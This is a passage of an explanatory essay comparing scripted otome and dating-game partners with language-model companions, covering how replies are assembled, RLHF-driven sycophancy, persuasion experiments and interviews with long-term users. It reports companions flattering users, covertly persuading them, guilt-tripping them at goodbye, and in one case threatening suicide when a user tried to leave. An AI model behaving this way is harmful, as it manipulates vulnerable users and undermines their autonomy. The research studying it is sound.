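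Poonsiriwong and colleagues would rather help people end the relationship well. They found more signs of closure when users ended it themselves, although one married man who deleted his companion to spend more time with his family wrote that he felt empty and broken. Their proposed designs include a companion in the form of a cloud, with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. They present these designs as illustrations and haven't shown that the designs reduce grief. A companion with a planned ending also wouldn't offer the open-ended relationship that attracted many LovePlus players.

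## What changes when no one has written the partner's lines?

Konami's staff wrote and recorded every line Rinko could say to Masano before he bought the game. Scaramouche's replies to Li didn't exist until she wrote to him, so nobody at ByteDance could have listed them beforehand. A company that runs a language-model companion controls the model, the material that goes into each reply and the checks that follow, but not the wording.

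### How a companion produces a reply

Suppose a woman writes to her companion, "My boss shouted at me again." A language model keeps no record of earlier messages, so the app first has to assemble a long text for it to continue. That text usually begins with a description of the character. In the tests designed for *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), this "character card" gives the character's name, relationship with the user, temperament and speaking style. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide to the companion app Chai, adds an example conversation to show the model how the character talks.

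The app next adds stored memories. It can search old conversations for passages related to the new message, so the word "boss" might bring up a complaint from three weeks ago. The research companion built for *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works this way. Replika says users can see and delete some of its memories, while others draw on patterns in their whole conversation history. The app then adds the recent conversation, ending with the new message.

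All of this has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The guide to SillyTavern, a program for role-play with language models, warns that a 1,000-token character description takes up half of a 2,048-token window and may leave room for only about three exchanges. Many current models have windows at least a hundred times larger, but several years of daily conversation can exceed those too, so the app must leave something out. Chai always keeps the character's personality and drops the example conversation as the chat grows.

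The model now generates each reply, and the app may check it before the user sees it. In a blog post about safety, Replika described software that sorts messages from both the user and the model into five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. For messages about self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, the app went back to sending replies that people had written in advance.

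Users also do some of the writing. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how people on Character AI try to keep a character consistent. One used the full 500-character limit to list personality traits and abilities, others supplied sample dialogue, and some edited replies they didn't like. An edited reply becomes part of the conversation the model continues, so it can influence what the character says next.

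### Why companions agree so readily

A scripted otome hero can flatter every player by telling her she is wonderful, but he can't tell one player that she is right to quit her job tomorrow. A language model can generate that reply, and some of the ways companies train models make this kind of agreement more likely.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers usually train a chatbot. They take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal responses. Then they collect ratings of the model's own responses and adjust it to make highly rated responses more likely. If the ratings come from people who like to hear that they are right, the model can learn to agree with them.

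OpenAI believes this contributed to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the ratings. Together with other changes, the clicks weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it, but no test measured sycophancy. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

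OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is a particular problem for a companion, because a user may give a comforting reply a thumbs-up whether or not it does them any good over the next year. Replika's blog post acknowledged the same tendency. Its example shows that agreement isn't always flattering, since the chatbot might agree with someone who typed "I'm not good enough".

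*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's rating and β is how strongly training favours highly rated replies, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 40% of the time. If agreeing earns a rating of 1, correcting the user earns 0, and β is 1, the model will agree 64% of the time after training. If the ratings are reversed, it will agree only 20% of the time.

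Real ratings sometimes favor sycophantic replies and sometimes favor corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, which are programs that predict which replies people will prefer, on questions that contained a user's mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

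However, ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues gave three sycophancy tests to three small open models at each stage of their training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, every model already had at least 92% of its score afterwards. The researchers suspect that much of the problem comes from the example responses developers use earlier in training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people preferred validating replies only slightly on average, and that this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

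These results suggest that a company could remove the thumbs-up button and still have a companion that agrees too much. They don't rule out the button as a cause, because the developers of the three open models used fixed collections of ranked replies, not clicks from people attached to a companion.

### Five differences from a script

| | Scripted partner | Language-model companion |
|---|---|---|
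| Does it respond to what the user discloses? | Only through choices the writers foresaw | Yes, though not always well |
| Does the story end? | Usually, and new lines run out even if it doesn't | Only when the user or the company stops |
| Do other fans share the character? | Yes, including the same lines | Sometimes, but each conversation is different |
| Does it make contact first? | Sometimes, with messages written for everyone | Increasingly, with messages about the user's own life |
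| Has anyone read the line beforehand? | Yes | No, apart from pre-written safety replies |

A companion that can respond to what a user discloses can also respond badly. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions. One user was pleased when a companion asked whether the jasmine from their last conversation had dried yet. But two days after a low mood, the same user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" Another user's character interrupted a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder, and kept returning to a painful experience that the user wanted to leave alone. A scripted character can't make these mistakes because it never learns what the user has been through.

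A companion app never runs out of replies, so users have one less reason to take a break. When Čupková and colleagues tested companion apps, they usually had long conversations that stopped only when their timer went off. Some otome players, by contrast, drift away when a studio is slow to release new episodes. But companion app users can still lose interest. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less connected to the chatbot from week to week.

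Users of language-model companions also have fan communities, such as the Reddit forum of more than 75,000 members described in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*. They can swap screenshots and advice on steering a companion's behaviour, but they haven't seen the same scenes. Thousands of otome players can compare notes on an alarming line and complain to the studio about it, whereas other chatbot users will only know about an alarming reply if the woman who received it shows them.

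Scripted partners can make contact first. The men in *Mystic Messenger* open chatrooms throughout the day, but every player gets messages from the same prewritten set. A language-model companion can write about the job interview its user mentioned yesterday. Replika now advertises "proactive check-ins" on its app store page, although one of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed had switched such messages off.

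The personal agents that companies launched in autumn 2026 can do more than send messages. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a request, through accounts the user has connected, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Meta, which makes the rival agent Muse, sells its agent as a romantic partner, but OpenAI didn't sell GPT-4o as one either. If people do fall in love with an agent, it will be able to act in their lives, for example by using their money to buy them a birthday present.

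### How often will a harmful line get through?

In Boyfriend Maker, an early dating app that the developer 36You offered in 2012, players dressed a cartoon boyfriend and typed messages to him. Alexander (2012) explains in *Hey, lil mama* that an update that August connected him to SimSimi, a chatbot whose users can teach it replies. Strangers had therefore written many of his lines, and 36You could not vet them before players saw them. On its website, the company disclaimed responsibility for anything the boyfriend said.

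The App Store listed Boyfriend Maker as suitable for children aged four and over. When PocketGamer.biz tested the app for *Sexually loaded virtual dating app Boyfriend Maker pulled from App Store*, the boyfriend referred to sex with underage and unconscious people. The app disappeared from the store that November. Pocket Gamer's *With a new age rating, 'sexually explicit' Boyfriend Maker makes App Store* reports that it returned about five months later as Boyfriend Plus. Alexander thought players loved the app in large part because it was unpredictable, so a version with safe lines might have been less popular.

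Checking lines in advance works for a script but not for a language model, as an example with invented numbers shows. An editor who reads 500 lines an hour can check a 20,000-line script in 40 hours. If she removes a harmful line, no player will hear it. Suppose that one in every 100,000 replies a model generates is harmful. Someone who gets 50 replies a day will receive 54,750 in three years, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99999^54,750, or about 42%. If the companion has a million such users, an editor would need 100,000 hours to check a single day's replies before they were sent, and every user would have to wait for an answer.

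A keen user could realistically get fifty replies a day. In Deng and colleagues' trial, 102 people had 17,305 exchanges with a companion in a week, about 24 per person per day, although the researchers had asked for only about ten minutes of daily use. At 24 replies a day, the risk over three years would be 23%.

The calculation also assumes that replies are independent, so each carries the same small risk whatever came before it. They aren't, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Once a companion has gone along with a dangerous idea, its agreement becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply, so harmful replies tend to cluster. Suppose they always come in runs of ten. At the same overall rate, a run begins only once in a million replies, and the user's chance of meeting one in three years falls from 42% to about 5%. But if she does meet one, she gets ten harmful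 replies in a row, perhaps when she is most distressed. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how many people encounter harmful replies and understate how serious the encounter is for those who do.

Tests of real products confirm that the risk depends heavily on the conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play vulnerable people in conversation with Replika. Across 25 high-risk scenarios, 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful. In one scenario, about how a person with an eating disorder tries to make up for having eaten, 62.5% of replies were harmful. Most conversations aren't about such things, so these percentages are a poor guide to the average risk.

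Liao and colleagues had ten models play companions while another model played the user and pressed them towards a particular harm. When the companion replied once, 9.8% of the conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% when it replied seven times. Some increase is inevitable, since seven replies give a model more chances to fail than one. But only 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations became unsafe at the first reply, so a company that tests its companion with single messages will miss most of these failures.

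The risk also varies between users, so a single figure such as one in 100,000 can't describe everybody's risk. Deng and colleagues ran their participants' exchanges through OpenAI's moderation software, which flags content such as violence and harassment. It flagged 24% of the exchanges in the least distressed group and between 6% and 11% in three groups with more anxiety, loneliness or depression. A flag doesn't mean that anyone came to harm, because a sword fight in a fantasy story could trigger one.

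### When players move a character into a chatbot

People who have loved the same character in a game and in a chatbot provide the closest comparison between scripted partners and chatbot partners. KrASIA, a business news site, interviewed several players of *Love and Deepspace*, a Chinese otome game with lifelike 3D characters. One of them, Chi Cheng, was a 29-year-old master's student in Canada who had downloaded the game to relieve exam stress and fallen in love with a character called Xavier. When she ran out of story, she wrote a description of his personality and gave it to ChatGPT and DeepSeek. She told the ChatGPT version about her day and asked it for advice, and she went on adventures with the DeepSeek version.

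The game had supplied new scenes about once a month, but the chatbots can always write more. Chi can exchange more than 50,000 words with them in a few days, and sometimes forgets to eat or sleep. Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users wrote 34 words at a time and Replika replied with 38. At those lengths, 50,000 words would be almost 700 exchanges, so 50 replies a day would be a low estimate for her. She now sees little reason to date real men, and said she would lose her mind if she had to give up the game and ChatGPT.

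Chi was already devoted to Xavier before she rebuilt him, and had spent more than 8,000 yuan (about 1,120 US dollars) on the game in five months. The chatbots can't have caused all of her attachment, but they removed the monthly wait and gave her a Xavier who could discuss her actual life.

Another player, Minnie, shows how disruptive the scripted game can be without a chatbot. She often left her favourite character, Rafayel, talking softly on her phone at home. Her husband objected to hearing another man's voice and offered her 20,000 yuan to stop playing for a year. She accepted, he paid the money into their daughter's savings account, and a week later she reinstalled the game because a new Rafayel card had come out. She has since limited herself to 15 minutes a day.

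Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old call centre operator in Japan, also began with a video game character. According to Reuters' *AI romance blooms as Japan woman weds virtual partner of her dreams* (2025), she had broken off her engagement after asking ChatGPT for advice about her fiancé. She later asked it whether it knew the character, Klaus. By trial and error she got it to imitate his way of talking, then developed her own version, Lune Klaus Verdure. They held a wedding in Okayama in October 2025. Wearing augmented-reality glasses, she faced Klaus on her phone and mimed placing a ring on his finger. A man who specialises in such weddings read out the groom's words, which ChatGPT had generated.

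Noguchi found a way to limit Klaus's sycophancy. After he told her that she could easily take time off work, she asked him not to say such things and added instructions for him to steer her away from skipping work or quitting. She also cut her use of ChatGPT from a peak of more than ten hours a day to less than two. She told Reuters that since the relationship began, she had been free of the outbursts and urges to harm herself that doctors had been unable to stop.

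That is a substantial benefit if it lasts, but the relationship was less than a year old, and Noguchi is one person describing her own recovery. Her solution also depends on a user noticing that her partner indulges her and wanting him to stop, and someone who enjoys the indulgence has no reason to write such instructions. A scripted Klaus would not have needed them, because lines written in advance could not have taken her job into account.

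Reporters chose these women because their stories were striking, and players who rebuild a character are probably among the most attached. Other people rely less on chatbots, even when one is available. You Nian, who loves another of the men in *Love and Deepspace*, was waiting for its studio to add a chat feature. A 41-year-old office worker in Japan, who married a character he had created on an app, told Reuters that he sometimes uses AI to text her about his day. He regards this as a supplement, and said, "For the most part, I'm talking with her in my head."

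## Can a language-model companion persuade its users or keep them from leaving?

Yurina Noguchi changed what Klaus said about skipping work, but a companion can also influence its user. It might change what users believe, keep them talking when they meant to stop, or get them to spend money or reveal something private. Researchers have studied changes in belief most closely, though mostly with people who had never talked to the chatbot before.

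### Political arguments with strangers

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side. People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to its side than people who had no persuasive conversation. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 10.5 points.

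GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive when people could talk to it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to supply information and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also trained a program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift someone's opinion most. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect for the open models they tested. The program resembles the reward models that can make a chatbot sycophantic, except that it scores replies for persuasion instead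 of approval. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Hackenburg's team found that tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, compared with an AI that did no tailoring. This seems to conflict with a well-known study of debates by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in Lausanne, but the figure Kuhn gives for that study in *Artificial empathy* compares a tailored AI with people. According to Kuhn, AI systems were nearly twice as effective as humans when they had biographical information about the other person.

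The kind of information may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument that tailoring a message to someone's age or politics shouldn't help if that person gives those traits little weight. A companion may know about something its user cares about a great deal, such as last night's quarrel with her sister, so these experiments may underestimate how persuasive it could be when it uses its memories.

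Language models can also persuade people better than professionals do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said, the debaters who returned were still 4.1 points behind. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters had written 54 and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

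Replika usually writes messages too short to include many facts. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by almost ten points.

When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a companion could repeat its argument. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the effect would be 10 points after the first conversation and 14 after the second, and would level off at just under 17. Real effects may not accumulate this way, and the researchers say that the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing. *Talk2AI* (2026) may help, because it provides records of four rounds of persuasive conversations with 770 Italians.

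### Persuasion by a familiar assistant

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a companion can persuade a user who already loves it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest, using an assistant that people had got used to. The researchers built a service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally over the next eight weeks. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

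Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert assistant had few chances to persuade people about basic income. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, yet over the eight weeks the topic came up in an average of three conversations when the assistant argued for it and fewer than two when it argued against it. Forty per cent of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

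The lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. If the covert assistant influenced only the 60% who saw a mention, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so a passing remark must persuade people much less than a sustained argument.

This is fairly reassuring about the risk of a company covertly spreading political opinions through companions, but less so about companions' influence on personal decisions. A woman who never mentions basic income to her companion may still ask it about her boyfriend every night. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably, participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

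Participants' trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of five in the first month. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied more personal conversations by asking 992 people to seek relationship advice from a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and others had neither. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, although personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information.

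The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the subject of conversation affects users' reliance on a chatbot more than its warmth does. They measured reliance by asking whether people had acted on the AI's advice or used its information, and whether they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Warmer versions raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100 compared with colder ones, while talking about emotional matters raised it by 8.6 points compared with talking about politics.

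A companion can also influence users by agreeing with them, an effect that experiments on changing people's minds don't measure. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) said she had admitted to her companion that she gave up easily. It replied that backing away "isn't weakness" and could be very smart. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. The companion hadn't changed her mind about anything, but it may have made giving up easier for her the next time.

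### When a user says goodbye

A language-model companion can argue with a user who says they are going to bed. Scripted games can't respond to that decision, though they keep players coming back through scarcity, such as outfits sold for a limited time.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

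About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, for example by pretending to grab the user's arm.

Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid such replies, but it doesn't prove that the other companies planned theirs. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce a clingy goodbye without anyone asking for one. Still, a company that earns more when people stay longer has little incentive to remove such goodbyes.

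People often stop typing without saying goodbye. In three collections of real chats, they said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, although the share rose above half in some of the longest.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent an average of 0.2 more messages. The most effective manipulative reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept people for 98 seconds, and they sent an average of 3.6 more messages. A plea not to leave, in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, kept them for 42 seconds.

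The abstract describes increases of up to 14 times, but the multiple is so large because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds. If it worked on someone every night for a year, it would take up a little over eight hours of their time, though they would presumably learn to ignore it.

The people who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger at manipulative replies led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite to Jessie, so some of the extra time was spent leaving politely.

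Guilt made no measurable difference, but none of these people had talked with Jessie for more than 15 minutes. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" message had the same effect after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. That comparison can't show what happens after two years, when a plea not to leave might make someone feel much guiltier.

Users' anger might discourage companies from using some of these tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating out of 100 was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea, 74 after the pretended grab of the arm, and only 43 after the "one more thing" message. People resented this last tactic least, even though it had kept users longest, so a company could use it without losing many customers.

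Warm conversation can make people want more of it, even when the AI doesn't use a trick to keep them from leaving at the end. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to warmer versions for four weeks were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to colder ones. By then, however, people rated the warmer versions only 4 points more engaging than the colder ones, down from 11. Among all participants, 23% grew sadder about losing the AI while liking it less.

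### What companions said to 16 young adults

De Freitas's participants had no existing relationship with a companion. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who were in a romance with a companion or had ended one. All had begun the romance between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats, so the study includes companions' words as well as users' memories. Only four of the relationships had lasted a year or more.

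The two researchers describe three kinds of behaviour, which they call manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating relational boundaries. Manufactured intimacy could begin with a small gesture. One woman's chatbot wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and added an acknowledgement to "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another woman's companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth".

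Companions fostered co-dependency by appearing to need care. When a student told the companion he had created in ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved him, whatever she answered. Many companions also ended each reply with a question, which removed the natural stopping points from a conversation.

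The boundary violations included unwanted sexual messages and jealousy. While one woman was visiting her human boyfriend, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me". When another woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

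Somebody had based that character on a mentally ill man in a book, so the company may not have intended the threat. Chen and Hiniker argue that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but interviews with users can't show what a company intended. The researchers recruited some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share, so the study shows what companions can say but not how often they say it.

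The pressure to stay did not always work. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, including the one with the suicide threat. A woman who was about to delete Replika after her exams said that its farewell "made me second-guess everything", but that relationship also ended.

An AI companion can take up too much of someone's life even when the relationship isn't romantic. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities for signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to quit. They found signs of strong attachment in descriptions of AI romantic partners, but signs of disruption to daily life were more frequent in descriptions of AI coaches and guardians. Because these findings are inferred from posts, they can't establish that anyone was addicted or that the chatbot was the cause.

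### Spending and confiding

A chatbot can strongly influence what people choose to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. They randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored in their own records, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Of the people who used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

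Warning people in advance and marking the books "Sponsored" lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. This result is less encouraging than that of the earlier label experiment, in which telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. Without the warning, 22% of people noticed any bias in the persuasive chatbot.

But the participants weren't spending their own money. They could also swap their book for a dollar, and people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as anyone else. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people from one book to another, but not that it can get them to spend more than they can afford.

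One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that her AI boyfriend would block her when they quarrelled, and that winning him back used up her free daily messages until she had to pay for more. The quarrels worked a little like blind goods, which also make money from buyers' frustration.

People seem to need little persuasion to confide in a chatbot. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above their ratings for the other signs of attachment. A warmer chatbot added only 2.5 points. The type of conversation had a larger effect. Comfort was 4 points higher in emotional conversations than in political ones at the start, and 9 points higher after four weeks. A company may therefore not need to trick a lonely user into revealing when she is most likely to buy something.

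### Persuasion in the user's interest

The same abilities could benefit users. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. AI can also change what people do. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

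A companion might likewise persuade someone to see friends or a doctor. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the effects on people's opinions and on their actions were uncorrelated, so a companion could convince a lonely woman that friends matter without getting her to call one.

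Companions sometimes encourage human contact. When the woman with Replika said she wanted to go out and talk to people, the chatbot agreed, then added, "But until then, you always have me." The reply may have comforted her, but it also gave her a reason to stay at home.

Chen and Hiniker suggest that companions should accept a break-up gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. Companies could also test more active encouragement by randomly assigning willing users to a companion that regularly suggests calling a friend or making an overdue appointment, then counting the calls and appointments over several months. The encouragement would have worked only if users made more calls and appointments, rather than just intending to, and kept doing so after the first week.

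## What do long-term users of language-model companions report?

Most people in the persuasion experiments had only just met the chatbot. To learn what living with a language-model companion is like, researchers in several studies published in 2025 and 2026 interviewed people who had one, asked to see parts of their chats or analysed their online posts. Giard, Galbraith, and Karhulahti and Välisalo used similar methods to study love for scripted characters, so we can check which of their findings recur with language-model companions.

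### Who took part

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people, mostly women, about romantic or otherwise intimate relationships with AI. They recruited on rednote, a Chinese social media platform, and accepted only people who had written at least ten posts or comments there about an AI partner. The interviews, held between November 2024 and May 2025, lasted from 40 minutes to three hours. The main researchers had long experience of otome games and similar media, and several interviewees were relieved that they didn't have to defend themselves. This probably made them more candid, though the researchers acknowledge that their familiarity could have made their interpretations too favourable.

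These 30 people had between 1 and 58 months of experience with AI partners. Half had eight months or less, and only eight people had more than a year.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how the relationships of 16 young adults began, developed and sometimes ended. Chen and Hiniker's other paper, on companions that resist a break-up, lists participants with the same ages, apps and relationship lengths, so the two papers report one study of the same 16 people and can't confirm each other. In the study's week-long "diary" part, twelve participants looked back through old chats and chose screenshots of important moments, and another shared a complete chat log.

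The 13 people interviewed for *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* were older, and seven were between 35 and 44. The researchers also ran an online survey for people who had been close to a chatbot for at least two months. They kept only 43 of the 502 responses after removing spam and implausible answers. An open survey that offers payment evidently attracts many people who have no companion.

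Two other studies relied entirely on Reddit posts. *My Boyfriend is AI* used 1,506, and Agarwal and colleagues searched 248,830 for signs of addiction. Both included posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which also supplied most of the Reddit material for *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*. When these studies agree, it may be partly because they quote the same people.

### Familiar comforts

Many users valued a partner who couldn't hurt or reject them, as Masano had with LovePlus. One of Pang's interviewees had lost hope in human relationships after her boyfriend cheated on her. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote of an AI partner, "He will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money." An otome player had told Gao and colleagues almost the same thing about a male character whose lines were all scripted.

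Users also report that their companions comfort them in a crisis. One student in Chen and Hiniker's study was crying on the floor before an exam, certain that no human could help, when she messaged her companion and began to feel calmer. Comfort doesn't always require a reply, since songs helped Akihiko Kondo recover from his depression. But a companion that replies also lets people discuss their problems without imposing on friends. The same student said that after talking to it she felt she had "got my socialization for the day" without bothering anyone.

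Users of language-model companions also report the kind of stigma that users of scripted partners face. A Brazilian man said the worst part of his relationship was being unable to tell anyone, because they would call him crazy. A young woman began to wonder whether what she was doing was all right after watching videos that mocked people who confide in AI. Some of Pang's interviewees defended AI romance as an extension of otome games, which are more established in East Asia. Users of language-model companions also encounter hostility to AI itself, which users of scripted partners largely avoid. One man lied about his companions to artist friends who strongly opposed AI, and he hated doing it.

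Users of both kinds of partner get bored. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants ran out of things to talk about as the conversations became repetitive. One Reddit user could predict what their companion would say next, and found its once comforting words hollow. A language model can always produce another reply, but it may not feel new. Some otome players quit for lack of new episodes, but they knew that a writer might eventually surprise them.

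### Effects on relationships with people

Several young adults said their companion had taught them to communicate better. One woman learned to say when she was upset instead of waiting until she exploded. Another called her months with Replika "a trial run". Her companion repeatedly told her that she was funny and should talk to people, and she arrived at college confident enough to befriend people she would otherwise have been too awkward to approach. During the relationship, however, she had stopped joining calls with her existing friends and spent her evenings texting the companion.

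Koike and colleagues found that the average student doubted a dating simulation could teach social skills. A companion can at least respond to what a user writes. But these users described their own progress, and nobody asked their friends whether they had become easier to talk to. Starting college may also explain the progress reported by the woman who used Replika.

Companions also changed what people wanted from a human partner. One woman wanted someone who listened, because her ex-boyfriend never had. A man who used Grok as his "perfect model" now noticed people's faults immediately. Another admitted that he wanted a girlfriend to be "a little more obedient", since his companion accepted him unconditionally. Surveys and interviews with otome players had also found both clearer standards and unrealistic hopes. The wish for obedience seems more specific to companions that users create themselves,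 because otome players can't rewrite the hero.

These young adults described mixed effects on their relationships with other people. One woman said she had become calmer when others lashed out at her, because her companion had taught her to pause and identify her feelings. She also found it harder to comfort anyone else after months of having her own feelings validated. More of the complaints were about losing interest in people than about losing patience with them. One participant talked less to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". Another felt she had already had her ideal relationship with a chatbot, and could now accept a marriage without love if her family arranged one.

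Some users have both a human partner and an AI one, including ten of Pang's 30 interviewees and five of the 13 in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*. One woman's relationship with her human partner improved once the AI had relieved her stress. Another described her husband as "the daily necessity" and her AI as her soulmate. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that 72.1% of users are single, but that category also includes every post that didn't mention a human partner, so the true share is unknown.

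The Reddit posts don't show whether companions commonly displace human relationships. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 3.1% of posts described improved relationships with people, 2.0% described damaged ones, and 4.0% described neutral or mixed effects. The other 91% or so didn't mention any effect on these relationships.

### Treatment, secrets and refusals

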